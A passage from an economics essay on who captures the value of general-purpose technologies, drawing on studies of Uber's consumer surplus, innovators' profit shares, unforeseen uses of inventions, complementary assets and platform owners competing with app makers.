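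The economists compared passengers on either side of many such jumps, using almost 50 million observations from Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco in 2015. A 10 percent price increase generally cut bookings by only about 4 to 6 percent. They used these responses to estimate a demand curve and, from it, passengers' surplus, which is the value of the rides to them beyond what they paid. UberX, the cheaper service with private drivers, gave passengers about $2.9 billion of surplus in the four cities that year and about $6.8 billion in the whole country. That was about $1.60 for every dollar they spent. If Uber kept a quarter of the fare, passengers gained more than six times its revenue.

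This estimate may overstate what Uber added, because it describes people who had already opened the app and wanted a car right then. If Uber had disappeared for good, many of them would have found another way to travel, bought a car or gone out closer to home. Few passengers faced very high surge multipliers, so the top of the demand curve is partly guesswork. Hall worked for Uber, which supplied the data. Fares in 2015 were also low partly because investors were covering Uber's losses, so some of the surplus came from Uber's shareholders.

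To illustrate how the benefit is divided, suppose a passenger pays a $20 fare. The driver gets $12, $4 goes to insurance, and Uber has $4 left for everything else. Real shares vary a lot by place. While lobbying California to require less insurance, Uber said that insurance took about a third of the average fare there.

- **The driver** has to pay for fuel and wear on the car and gives up time. Keith Chen and co-authors estimated in 2019 that Uber drivers' surplus, the pay above the least they would have accepted for those hours, came to about 40 percent of their earnings. On $12 this is $4.80.
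- **The insurer** passes most of its $4 on to people injured in crashes. It may not make money at all: James River, which insured much of Uber's American business, dropped it at the end of 2019 because it was not profitable enough.
- **Uber** spends most of its $4 on card fees, customer support, marketing and engineers. At the profit rate of the third quarter of 2026, it keeps about 47 cents.
- **The passenger**, at $1.60 for each dollar spent, gains $32.

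The passenger, the driver and Uber together gain a little over $37, and Uber gets about 1.3 percent of that. Even if the estimate of the passenger's gain is double the true figure, Uber's share rises to only about 2 percent. The total leaves out people who lost money, such as owners of New York taxi medallions. A medallion cost more than $1 million in 2014 but sold for less than $200,000 a few years later, and some drivers had borrowed heavily to buy one.

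Uber's small share is not unusual. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. When a new method cuts costs, a firm can pass the saving to customers through lower prices or keep it as extra profit. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with prices and profits across American business outside farming to estimate how much firms kept. He found that they kept about 7 percent of the saving at first, and that this extra profit then shrank by about a fifth every year as rivals caught up.

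If an innovation saves $100 a year, the firm behind it keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. Its profits from the innovation will never total more than $35, while the public goes on saving nearly $100 each year. After sixteen years, the firm has kept about 2 percent of the $1,600 saved. Nordhaus got 2.2 percent by discounting future years instead of stopping at a fixed date.

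The 2.2 percent figure is an average over the whole economy, based on productivity statistics that capture gains from cheaper goods better than gains from new ones. Apple may well have kept a larger share of what the iPhone was worth. But the estimate suggests that the difference in gains between layers, which the analogy is about, is small compared with the difference between companies and their customers.

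### Whether the application won

People using smartphones gained much more than the firms that built them, so by that measure the application won. But investors cannot buy a share of the gains that went to users, such as Uber's passengers.

If winning is measured by profit, premise 2 is false of Uber and most companies like it. The largest profits went to Apple, which owned a platform, and Google, which owned both a platform and the most profitable service on it. Meta came next without owning a phone or an operating system, so an application company could do extremely well. But Meta was already an established firm when phones became important to its business, and it succeeded with a use that everyone already knew.

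ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a better example than Uber of a newcomer with an app becoming one of the smartphone's biggest businesses. It began in 2012 with a news app for phones, owned no smartphone platform, and reportedly took in about $155 billion in revenue in 2024. In 2025 it bought back shares from employees at a price that valued the company at more than $330 billion, over twice what Uber is worth now. It was still worth less than a tenth as much as Apple.

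The premise is strongest for early investors. Benchmark multiplied its money several hundred times on Uber, while someone who bought Apple shares on the day the iPhone went on sale had 57 times their money by the end of 2024. But Benchmark had to pick Uber out of hundreds of young companies, most of which returned little or nothing, whereas the Apple investor only had to recognise a famous company with a product already in the shops. A fair comparison would set Apple's return against the combined return on all those young companies.

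## Why the uses of a general technology are hard to foresee

Uber is only one case, so to expect the same of other general-purpose technologies, we need a reason why their makers would keep missing good uses. The best reason is that makers know much more about the technology than about the problems it could solve.

### What the inventors expected

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), collected cases where capable people misjudged their own inventions. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. Lasers now send telephone calls through optical fibre. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the fibre cables of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. The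 lawyers' mistake was understandable, because the optical fibre of the early 1960s was too crude for telephone calls, and they would have had to foresee a second invention to see the laser's use in communications.

Guglielmo Marconi expected people to use radio for private messages where wires couldn't reach, and thought his customers would be shipping lines, newspapers and navies. When someone proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon. David Sarnoff saw that radio could bring news and music into every home, and he built RCA around that idea. Sarnoff had worked for Marconi's American company since he was fifteen, so he was hardly an outsider, although Rosenberg presents him as an uneducated immigrant with more imagination than the inventor.

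Around 1949 Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea that computers had a large market. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes working at the same time. Watson was probably right about the demand for such machines, but he did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become. As late as 1956 the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine built to solve differential equations also suited a department store's billing. By then some companies were already running their payrolls on computers. IBM changed course and became the world's largest computer maker, so a firm can miss a use at first and still profit from it later.

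Rosenberg also thinks people tend to see a new technology as a supplement to an old one. Alexander Graham Bell titled his telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy", and early railway promoters expected their lines to feed the canals.

Rosenberg calls this evidence "anecdotal". He chose inventions that turned out to be important, so he was bound to find people who had underestimated them. He did not count the forecasts that came true, or the technologies that never found the uses people expected. Joel Mokyr illustrates the second omission in his published reply to Rosenberg, where he points out that people in the 1950s had plenty of imagination and used it to predict that space travel would be common by the 1990s. Someone who learns from Rosenberg that experts underestimate new technologies may end up overestimating them.

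### Eight uses for one printer

Scott Shane's *Prior Knowledge and the Discovery of Entrepreneurial Opportunities* (2000) is less affected by hindsight because it follows a single invention and includes the people who failed with it. In 1989 four researchers at MIT, led by Ely Sachs, invented a form of three-dimensional printing. Their machine spreads a thin layer of powder, deposits a liquid binder wherever the object should be solid, and repeats this for each layer. The operator then removes the loose powder.

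MIT's licensing office kept records of everyone who investigated the invention as a business opportunity, whether or not they went ahead. Shane found eight teams in these records. In 1997 and 1998 he interviewed 22 people for a total of 30 hours, and checked what they told him against business plans, contracts and letters.

| Team | What its members knew | Use they saw | Outcome by about 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
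| Z Corp | Machine design, industrial design, renovating buildings | A cheap, fast office machine for making design models | Company funded by its founders |
| Therics | 25 years in the drug industry | Pills that release a drug at set times | Company with venture funding |
| Specific Surface | Ceramics, filters for power stations | Ceramic filters for hot gas | Company with venture funding |
| Soligen | Prototyping machines for carmakers | Moulds for casting metal parts | Public company |
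| 3D Partners | Architecture | A service making architects' models | Gave up: market too small |
| 3D Orthopedics | Surgery, replacing teeth and bone | Artificial bone made to fit the patient | Gave up: no venture funding |
| 3D Imaging | Health-care consulting, software for printing in several materials | Coloured models for planning surgery | Gave up after losing a business-plan contest |
| Conferences | Dealing in art, collecting sculpture | Shops that turn photographs into busts | Gave up: technology unsuitable |

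Each team saw one use for the technology, in a market its members already knew, and no team saw a second until someone else revealed it. Marina Hatsopoulos of Z Corp said that printing pills would not have occurred to her "in a thousand years". The teams therefore did not compare several possible businesses and choose the most profitable. Therics estimated its market at $9 billion and Z Corp estimated its own at $100 million, but Z Corp's founders could not have chosen pills because they had never thought of them.

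Small differences in knowledge also mattered. Z Corp and 3D Partners both thought of architects as customers. The 3D Partners team knew only architecture and could run a printer but not design one, so it planned a model-making service in a market worth about $10 million. Z Corp's founders could build machines and had studied industrial design, which led them to a market ten times as large.

None of the four inventors started a company. Fortune, the Financial Times and the Economist had all written about the printing process, yet after almost a decade Shane knew of only eight business ideas for it. The publicity was little help to readers who didn't have a problem the printer could solve.

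Shane's subjects explained their own insights years later and may have made them sound neater than they were. His sample also included only teams that had come up with an idea, so we don't know how many filter engineers or surgeons heard about the printer and saw no use for it. People may need to know a market to see a use for a technology there, but the study can't show how often that knowledge is enough.

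Shane argues that people recognise such opportunities without searching for them, and all eight teams said they had found theirs this way. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, a study of people who alter IKEA products, puts more weight on search. It argues that people who start from a problem are less likely to get stuck on a product's usual purpose. The two accounts overlap in the case of Yehorem Uziel of Soligen, who wasn't looking for a printer but had wanted to change metal casting well before he heard of MIT's.

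### Knowledge that is costly to move

A maker could try to solve this by asking people in other industries what they need. The economist Eric von Hippel explained in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) why this often fails. He calls information "sticky" when it costs a lot to move to another place in a form that someone there can use.

Much practical knowledge is hard to put into words. A doctor may diagnose an illness correctly without being able to list the rules she followed. There may also be too many details to pass on, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. One scientist described how an attempt to copy a gravity-wave detector could fail because the original team forgot to mention that a technician weighed down the glued parts with a physics journal. The recipient also needs enough background to understand the information.

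These costs can be large even when both sides cooperate. Von Hippel cites a study by David Teece of 26 projects that moved a company's technology from one country to another. Passing on the know-how, apart from the equipment and blueprints, accounted for 19 percent of the total cost on average and as much as 59 percent. Von Hippel's *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design* (1995) adds that needs change as people gain experience with a product. A maker's survey may therefore soon be out of date.

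When users' needs are hard to explain, it can be easier to give them the technology than to have its maker learn what they need. Apple did something like this when it gave outside developers tools for writing iPhone apps. A taxi fleet could then use the phone's GPS for dispatch without understanding how GPS worked, and without Apple having to learn about dispatch.

This theory fits Taxi Magic better than Uber. Taxi fleets knew far more about dispatching cars than Kalanick and Camp did, and Uber's later lead depended more on law and money than on knowledge of passengers' needs.

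Sticky information can also give the maker an advantage. Some uses require a deep understanding of the technology, which may be as hard for an outsider to acquire as knowledge of customers is for the maker. We should expect outsiders to do best where the technology is easy to use and the customer's problem is hard to understand.

### Letting outsiders try

Outsiders also need access. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2008), in *The Generative Pattern*, calls a system "generative" if people of many kinds can add to it without anyone's approval and so change it in ways its makers did not expect. He lists five features that make a system more generative:

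- **Leverage:** it makes difficult jobs much easier.
- **Adaptability:** people can turn it to many different tasks.
- **Ease of mastery:** many people can learn to work with it.
- **Accessibility:** they can get hold of it and of the information they need.
- **Transferability:** they can easily pass their changes on to others, including people with less skill.

The personal computer and the internet score highly on all five. Anyone could write a program and send it to millions of people, and the designers of the internet's basic rules made few assumptions about what the network would carry. By contrast, CompuServe, an online service of the 1980s, had to build every technical improvement itself. AT&T banned other companies' devices from its telephone network for years. After the law forced it to allow them, outsiders supplied answering machines and the modem, which let computers exchange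 data over telephone lines.

Zittrain attributes some missed uses to incentives. Managers at a successful firm focus on their most profitable customers and see little reason to risk a comfortable business. Christie's and Sotheby's were well placed to start online auctions, but eBay did it. In such cases the established firm may have foreseen the use and decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

The iPhone was only partly generative, since Apple at first limited outside developers to web apps and later reviewed each app before distributing it. These restrictions still allowed Uber to build a ride-hailing app, whether or not Apple had foreseen that use.

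The holder of exclusive rights can also block uses it has never thought of. MIT gave Therics the rights to all medical applications of its printer. When the 3D Imaging team later thought of surgical models, Therics already held the rights they needed, even though it planned to make pills. Shane regards such lost uses as a hidden drawback of exclusive licences. Exclusivity also has benefits, since a company may not spend years developing a drug if a rival can copy it.

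### New uses for old drugs

In medicine, researchers can count new uses instead of collecting stories about them. Biologists use the word "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. In *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving* (2017), Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio applied the idea to drugs approved for sale in the United States.

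Drugs are useful for studying how technologies gain new uses because the American regulator approves each one for specific uses, which gives researchers a dated record of what it was originally for. Doctors may then prescribe it for other conditions, and medical databases list these later uses. The researchers compared the later uses with the original ones and separated extensions of a drug's existing function from new functions, called exaptations. About 42 percent of the new uses were exaptations. Most of the radical innovations in the sample were exaptations, and nearly all of the radical ones were in markets very distant from the drug's first market.

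The 42 percent measures how often a drug's function changed, and the researchers did not try to establish what anyone had intended. They explain their test with the example of a cake pan that people throw for fun. The new use counts as an exaptation once a shop sells cake pans as flying discs, because customers then want the pan for something new, but a designer merely imagining it is not enough. That figure is close to the share of uses that were unforeseen, but not identical to it, because a company may plan a second function for a drug before it approaches the regulator.

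Cambridge Judge Business School's *Limits of drug repurposing* (2018) gives a much less encouraging figure. In a study of more than 800 new molecules over 32 years, only 2 percent of those that entered clinical trials reached the market in a different area from the one in which companies first tested them. The two results are compatible because Andriani and his co-authors started with new uses that people had already found, whereas the Cambridge study started with molecules entering trials, many of which never reach the market. The 2 percent figure is therefore the more relevant one for an investor who chooses a molecule at that stage in the hope of a surprising second use.

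The firms that make a technology sometimes discover its unforeseen uses themselves. Pfizer was testing Viagra as a heart drug when it found that the drug could treat erectile dysfunction. In 1945, Percy Spencer, an engineer at the radar manufacturer Raytheon, discovered microwave cooking when a radar component melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Raytheon sold the first microwave oven two years later. Makers are more likely to stumble on such uses because they spend so much time around the technology.

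### The arithmetic of many attempts

Outsiders can still have the better chance as a group, even if each of them is less capable than the maker. Suppose *n* people or firms each try to find a valuable use, and each has a probability *p* of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

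Suppose the owner of a technology makes 10 attempts to find a new use for it, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. If 1,000 outsiders try once each, with only a 0.5 percent chance apiece, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 percent. Just over 100 outsiders would match the owner, although each of the owner's attempts is ten times as likely to work.

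These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for smartphones or AI, but they show how someone could be right about outsiders and still lose money. On average, five of the 1,000 outsiders succeed, so any particular one has a 0.5 percent chance. An investor who picks 50 of them at random has only about a 22 percent chance of owning even one success. A skilled investor can improve on this, but believing that outsiders will find the best uses isn't enough to do so.

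The calculation also depends heavily on the attempts being independent of one another. Startup founders read the same news, hire from the same companies and pitch to the same investors, so many of them try the same thing. Suppose the 1,000 outsiders have only 20 different ideas between them, and everyone with the same idea succeeds or fails together. The chance of any success then falls from more than 99 percent to about 10 percent, well below the owner's 40 percent.

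All the attempts may also depend on something that none of the outsiders controls. Sunil Paul could not make his ride service work in 1999, and a thousand rivals with the same slow phones would probably have failed too. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the technology isn't ready and everyone fails, but if it is ready, each of a thousand outsiders has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. Each still has a 0.5 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 50 percent. The average number of successes is still five, but there are usually about ten if the technology is ready and none if it isn't.

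Correlation can also hurt the owner, because the same managers, with the same customers in mind, may choose all ten of its projects. Rosenberg argues that technological progress under uncertainty needs people who disagree about what will work. Shane's teams suggest that such disagreement comes from different work backgrounds. A drug researcher and an art dealer looked at the same printer and had almost nothing to copy from each other. A thousand founders with similar careers may therefore explore fewer uses than a hundred from different trades.

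The owner of a general technology is also at a disadvantage because it can try fewer uses than all other firms combined. This disadvantage would shrink if the owner could cheaply try thousands of varied uses itself, perhaps with AI systems that search for them.

There is a reasonable argument that outsiders, taken together, will find many of the uses that a technology's makers miss, provided that there are enough of them, they differ from one another and they have access to the technology. This argument doesn't show which outsiders will find those uses or who will keep the profit. ITIF's *Missing Markets for Innovation* (2026) argues that companies develop too few new uses for approved drugs, even though this tends to cost less and carry less risk than developing a new drug. A new use can be valuable to patients but still be a poor investment for the company that finds it.

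## Who keeps the profit from a new use

Anyone who finds a valuable use for a technology can expect imitators. How much the finder profits depends on how soon the imitators arrive and what advantages the finder still has over them.

### Computers and containers

Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, argued in a 2025 essay for Colossus that newcomers profit from a new technology when it takes large companies by surprise. Large companies stay out of a market while they doubt that it will be worth much, which gives startups time to grow. If everyone can see that the business will work, they all enter at once and compete away the profit. Neumann's two main cases are the personal computer, which made thousands of people rich, and the shipping container, which in his account made almost none of the people who worked on it rich.

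Intel's engineers invented the microprocessor in 1971 because they were tired of designing a new set of chips for every desktop calculator. Hobbyists wanted to build their own computers around it, but Intel's 8080 microprocessor had a list price of $360. MITS, which made an early personal computer called the Altair, got the chip for $75 by buying in bulk and still barely made a profit. Around 1975 MOS Technologies began selling a rival chip for $25, and at that price Steve Wozniak could afford to build a prototype of the first Apple computer.

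IBM, HP and DEC, the established computer makers, ignored personal computers because their customers weren't asking for them. Neumann searched the New York Times for 1976, the year Apple began, and found only four articles that mentioned them. As late as 1979, Apple ran advertisements asking readers what they did with their computers. IBM released its own personal computer in August 1981, eight months after Apple had raised $100 million on the stock market. Neumann thinks Apple would not have survived if IBM had entered the market in 1979.

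Once investors noticed the disk drive market, competitors quickly entered it. The venture capitalist Dave Marquardt backed Seagate in 1980, and his investment had grown 40-fold when the company went public a year later. Other investors put about $270 million into disk drives over the next three years. By 1983 more than 70 companies were competing, and their valuations collapsed.

In 1956 Malcom McLean's company, later called SeaLand, launched the first container ship, the Ideal-X. Freight could pass from truck to ship without anyone unpacking it, which saved labour and cut the time ships sat in port. Everyone understood what containers could save, but most people doubted that McLean could get past the dockworkers, politicians, regulators and railways that stood to lose. He avoided trouble by converting war-surplus ships, working a dying coastal trade and docking in Newark instead of Manhattan.

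Around 1965 it began to look as though he might, and every large shipping line entered the business. Containers still carried less than 1 percent of trade in 1968, but the lines were adding ships so fast that they had too much capacity for years. A price war followed, and then mergers and cartels. McLean sold SeaLand to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in January 1969. The shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig had bought shares at $8.50 in 1965 and sold them at $50 in 1969. Neumann struggles to find anyone else who grew rich from containers themselves, apart from shipbuilders and port contractors. Reynolds was disappointed with its purchase. McLean bought another shipping line in 1978 and had bankrupted it by 1986.

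The larger gains from containers went to companies that used them to ship their goods. IKEA was a provincial Scandinavian business in 1972, but its flat-packed furniture suited containers, and by 2008 it was the largest furniture retailer in the world. Walmart held less stock because deliveries had become more predictable. Furniture makers in North Carolina also used containers, importing cheap pieces from China to compete with IKEA, but their suppliers eventually took the business from them.

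IKEA and Walmart are good evidence that users of a technology can gain more than its makers. But both used shipping containers to move goods cheaply, as McLean intended from the start, so they are not evidence that the gains go to firms that find unforeseen uses.

Neumann's dates also fit his explanation badly. McLean had about nine years before the large lines followed him, while Apple had five before IBM did. If delay mattered most, McLean should have done better than Apple. Neumann says that rivals and regulators moved too quickly for McLean to take control of the ports, sign exclusive agreements with shippers or make his own container the standard. Regulators did move early, since the United States Maritime Administration started work on a common standard in 1958. But nine years is a long time, and McLean may have had few ways to keep others out.

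The two cases differ in other ways too. Someone could start a computer company with a few $25 chips, whereas a container line needed ships, cranes and space in ports. The industry spent about $10 billion on container ships alone between 1967 and 1972. Neumann also places the container late in one of the long technological waves described by the economist Carlota Perez, when established firms are at their strongest. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from surprise.

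"Surprise" also covers two states of mind. The computer makers did not think small computers were worth selling, while the shipping lines knew what containers were for and expected them to fail. Uber's rivals were more like the shipping lines, because they understood the private-driver service but thought it was illegal. The finder's profit depends much more on how long capable rivals stay out than on why they do.

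### What a delay is worth

Suppose a firm earns a steady profit of π a year from its new use until rivals copy it after *T* years, when the profit drops to zero. If the interest rate is *r*, a dollar that arrives *t* years from now is worth e<sup>−*rt*</sup> dollars today. Adding up the discounted profit from now until year *T* gives

π(1 − e<sup>−*rT*</sup>)/*r*.

If π is $100 million and *r* is 10 percent, the profit from one year without copycats is worth about $95 million today, and the profit from five years is worth about $393 million. If nobody ever copied the business, its profit would be worth $1 billion. Five years therefore give the firm a little under 40 percent of what permanent protection would, and it needs almost seven years to get half.

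A head start is often worth less than this, because new businesses rarely earn their full profit at once. If the same firm earns nothing for four years and $100 million in the fifth, a five-year head start is worth only about $64 million. Uber did not make an annual operating profit until its fourteenth year, so no realistic head start would have directly covered its losses.

The formula is also too pessimistic because profit may not fall to zero when imitators arrive. Suppose the firm has a head start of only one year but then earns a third of its original profit forever. In the illustration, this is worth slightly more than a five-year head start with no profit afterwards. An investor therefore needs to know both when rivals will arrive and what they will be unable to copy.

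### Why inventors lose to imitators

The best-known theory of the profit that remains after competitors copy an innovation is in the economist David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper. Teece wanted to explain why the firm that introduces a product so often makes less from it than its followers do.

Teece starts with how easily others can copy an innovation, which depends on the technology and on the law. The formula for Coca-Cola's syrup is easy to protect because the company can sell the drink without revealing the recipe. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best way to use limited resources, is almost impossible to protect because anyone who reads it can use it. Patents help a good deal with new chemicals and simple mechanical inventions, but in many other fields rivals can design around them at modest cost.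 Where copying is hard, which Teece regards as the exception, the inventor can license the idea or take time to build a business.

If copying is easy, who profits depends partly on timing. Early versions of a product tend to differ widely, and the first firm may well have chosen the wrong one. De Havilland put its Comet jet into airline service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707, but the Comet had technical and commercial flaws. The company had spent too much money and lost too much of its reputation to switch to a design like Boeing's. Imitators can improve on a pioneer's idea until buyers settle on a dominant design. After that, firms compete mainly on price, which favors those that can make and sell the product cheaply.

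This is where complementary assets become decisive. They are the things a firm needs besides the invention, such as factories, distribution, trained staff and customer support. Teece distinguishes them by how closely they are tied to the innovation:

- **Generic assets** serve many purposes. Most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory can make other shoes, so an inventor can hire a manufacturer without depending on it.
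- **Specialised assets** involve dependence in one direction, either of the innovation on the asset or of the asset on the innovation.
- **Cospecialised assets** need the innovation as much as it needs them. Container ships are of little use without terminals that can handle containers, and the terminals are of little use without the ships.

An inventor can rent a generic asset at a competitive price, but the owner of a scarce specialised or cospecialised asset can demand a large part of the profit, or in the extreme case all of it. The inventor could try to build its own, but an imitator that already has one will usually be quicker.

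Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements into images of slices through the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company that also sold records and films. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, where it was an immediate success. But hospitals had never owned such a complicated machine and needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI could not provide enough of either and was slow to see how much they mattered.

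General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment to American hospitals, where they had service staff and good reputations. They could take a scanner apart and see how it worked. General Electric began accepting orders in 1976. The next year the American government started requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the market just as competition was growing. Technicare overtook EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon passed Technicare. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the scanner. The same year, the collapse of its scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to Thorn, another British company. General Electric later bought what remained of the scanner business.

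EMI had about three years before General Electric started taking orders. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims, so it kept collecting royalties. Teece thinks EMI could have done much better by partnering with a company such as Siemens. That might have worked, but he also warns that a partner can learn the technology and become a competitor.

The theory applies fairly well to Uber. Lyft and Sidecar could not protect the idea of using private drivers, and Uber already had the complementary assets when it copied them. Taxi Magic's complementary asset was its link to the taxi fleets, which were short of cars.

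### Why a general technology is hard to profit from

Teece wrote the original theory for inventions with one main purpose. *Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, covers inventions that serve several industries and keep improving. It calls these "enabling technologies", describes them as smaller versions of general-purpose technologies, and argues that their makers tend to keep a smaller share of the value they create.

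One reason is that a product designed for every market is seldom the best one in any of them. A laser that can both drill metal and treat skin may do each job less well than a specialised laser, so customers will pay less for it. It also costs more to design.

Patents are also less useful. The inventor has to describe the uses it wants to protect when it files, and the uses of a general technology are hard to foresee. Even if the patent covers an industry, the inventor may know too little about that industry to notice infringement.

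The greatest difficulty may be complementary assets, because the inventor needs different ones in every market. In 1990 the startup Echelon launched LonWorks, a technology for connecting the sensors and controls in automated systems. Echelon tried to sell it for buildings, factories, homes, transport and utilities, although each had its own technical traditions and customers. Tens of millions of devices eventually used LonWorks standards, but Echelon sold for only $45 million in 2018.

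A maker that keeps only a small share of the value its technology creates can still earn a lot if many industries use it. In a hypothetical example, a specialised laser is worth $100 million to one industry, and its maker keeps half, or $50 million. A general laser is worth only $60 million to each industry that uses it, and its maker keeps a fifth, or $12 million from each. The maker of the general laser earns $48 million if four industries use it, slightly less than the maker of the specialised laser, but $60 million if five do.

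Gambardella and colleagues expect a maker to do better if it owns the necessary assets in many industries, or can afford to buy them. A maker without them can still do well by licensing if it has strong legal protection, a product that can compete with specialised ones, and enough knowledge of its customers' industries to enforce its rights. Buyers in different industries don't compete, so the maker can offer each an exclusive licence for its own field and charge more. Licensing works best for simple technologies, because adapting a complicated one to every industry can use up the profit.

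Their statistical evidence covers only part of the argument. They studied 7,290 inventions from a survey of inventors with European patent applications dating from 2003 to 2005, and measured each invention's generality by how many different fields the later patents citing it came from. For specialised inventions whose owners lacked complementary assets, stronger legal protection was associated with slightly more licensing and selling, as Teece's theory predicts. A typical difference in protection corresponded to an increase of about 1.9 percentage points in the probability of licensing or selling. For general inventions, they found no statistically significant effect. This suggests that legal protection is less useful to owners of general technologies, but the study measured how firms commercialised their inventions, not how much the firms earned.

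### What a platform owner can take

An application company is also at risk because it depends on the platform's owner, which can charge a fee, offer a competing product or restrict access.

The simplest way for a platform's owner to take a share of the profit from a new use is to charge a fee. Apple long charged 30 percent on app sales and on digital purchases made inside apps. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) reports that Amazon charged outside sellers 6 percent of the price of a laptop but 45 percent for accessories to its own Kindle devices, which sellers prefer to offer on Amazon. Fees can also rise once businesses depend on a platform. *Commission Rate and Entry* (Hou, Teng and Wang) reports that several leading Android app stores in China raised their commission on games from 30 to 50 percent in August 2014.

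These fees are percentages of sales, so they take a much larger share of profit. A game that brings in $100 and costs $60 to develop and advertise leaves $40 before the fee. A 30 percent fee takes $30 of that, or three quarters of the profit. With a 50 percent fee, the developer loses $10.

Apple does not charge its commission on physical goods and services, including taxi rides, so Uber avoided it. If Apple had taken 30 percent of every fare, Uber could hardly have existed in its present form.

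A platform owner can take more of the profit from a successful product by selling that product itself. In June 2013, Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon. Ten months later, Amazon was selling 4,852 of them, or 3 percent. It was less likely to start selling products that required sellers to answer many customer questions, presumably because those take more work to sell. It favoured products with strong sales and good reviews, so the risk to a hit, the kind of product an investor hopes to own, is higher than 3 percent.

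Zhu and Liu paired each product Amazon had entered with a similar one it had left alone. Products that Amazon entered sold better afterwards and were cheaper to ship. Their original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped offering them, though more than 40 percent of sellers dropped their product even where Amazon stayed out. The economists then compared 954 affected sellers with 1,527 unaffected ones and found that the affected sellers cut the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1 percent relative to the others. Amazon chose which products to enter, and matching can't remove every difference that influenced its choice, so something other than its entry may explain part of this gap.

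App makers react even before a platform's owner starts competing with them. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses*, identified 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 when Apple released something that competed with apps on its own phones. Google usually did the same on Android, often later, so a move by Apple warned Android developers of what was coming. Wen and Zhu examined three such cases: flashlights, podcasts and a feature that locks a phone to a single app. Compared with other developers, those under threat updated the affected apps 5.1 percent less and raised their prices by 1.8 percent, as if to earn what they could before Google entered. They also updated their other apps 4 percent more and released 3 to 10 percent more new apps. Developers with popular apps instead updated the threatened apps 7.8 percent more.

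These are modest changes in three kinds of app, one of which is Ng's example of a product that anyone could copy. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) is broader, covering 22 cases from 2016 to 2021 in which Apple released an app or added an iPhone software feature that competed with existing apps. Leyden compared these markets with similar Android apps, which Apple's move did not directly affect. After Apple entered, about 22 percent fewer new competitors appeared, but he could not detect any increase in the number of apps that left the market. Interest in the existing apps grew on average, mostly for those that differed from Apple's product, while interest in the closest substitutes did not grow or fell. The results varied so much across markets that the averages are a poor guide to any one of them.

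Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023), in *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace*, found that Apple's apps helped outside developers while Google's took users from them. Copying endangers firms whose products are close to the platform owner's, but it doesn't regularly drive everyone else out of the market. The drop in new competitors that Leyden found may matter more in the long run. If outsiders find the best uses because so many of them try, an owner that deters a fifth of them also makes it less likely that anyone will find the next one.

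A platform owner can do more damage by restricting access than by copying. *Friends or foes?*, Feng Zhu's 2019 survey, describes Meerkat, an app that let Twitter users broadcast live video to their followers. Twitter bought a rival called Periscope and cut off Meerkat's access to its records of who followed whom, and Meerkat disappeared. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) points out a less direct method: an owner of a general AI agent could change which outside tools the agent tries first.

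Platform owners have reasons not to compete with the businesses that depend on them. Intel has generally avoided competing with companies that build devices around its processors, because those companies have to invest heavily and would stop if they expected Intel to take the profit. A marketplace loses commissions when its sellers leave. A study of the Chinese retailer JD.com, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, includes this in its model by assuming that the platform won't enter a market if doing so would drive the sellers out. The assumption is reasonable for a store that wants variety, but it gives little comfort to the developer of a single app whose users would hardly notice if it vanished.

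Apple never started a taxi service. It had no drivers, insurance or experience with city regulators, and most of Uber's work took place outside the phone. By contrast, Apple could add everything a flashlight app did to its own software. A use that is far from the platform owner's business is harder for the owner to foresee and to copy, which may be part of why unforeseen uses appear to do so well. The finder may profit more because the use is far from the owner's business than because it was unforeseen.

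### Surprise without protection

Firms that find an unforeseen use for a technology can still lose the market to later entrants. VisiCalc, the spreadsheet that helped to sell the Apple II, led its market for only about three years. Lotus 1-2-3, a faster program for the IBM PC, went on sale in January 1983 and outsold VisiCalc that year. In 1985 Lotus bought the company that had written VisiCalc, but it later lost most of the market to Excel, made by Microsoft, which also owned Windows. MITS, which had started even earlier with the Altair computer, soon declined.

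Firms with strong complementary assets have often won without finding an unforeseen use. Royal Crown was the first company to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which had much better distribution, copied both almost immediately.

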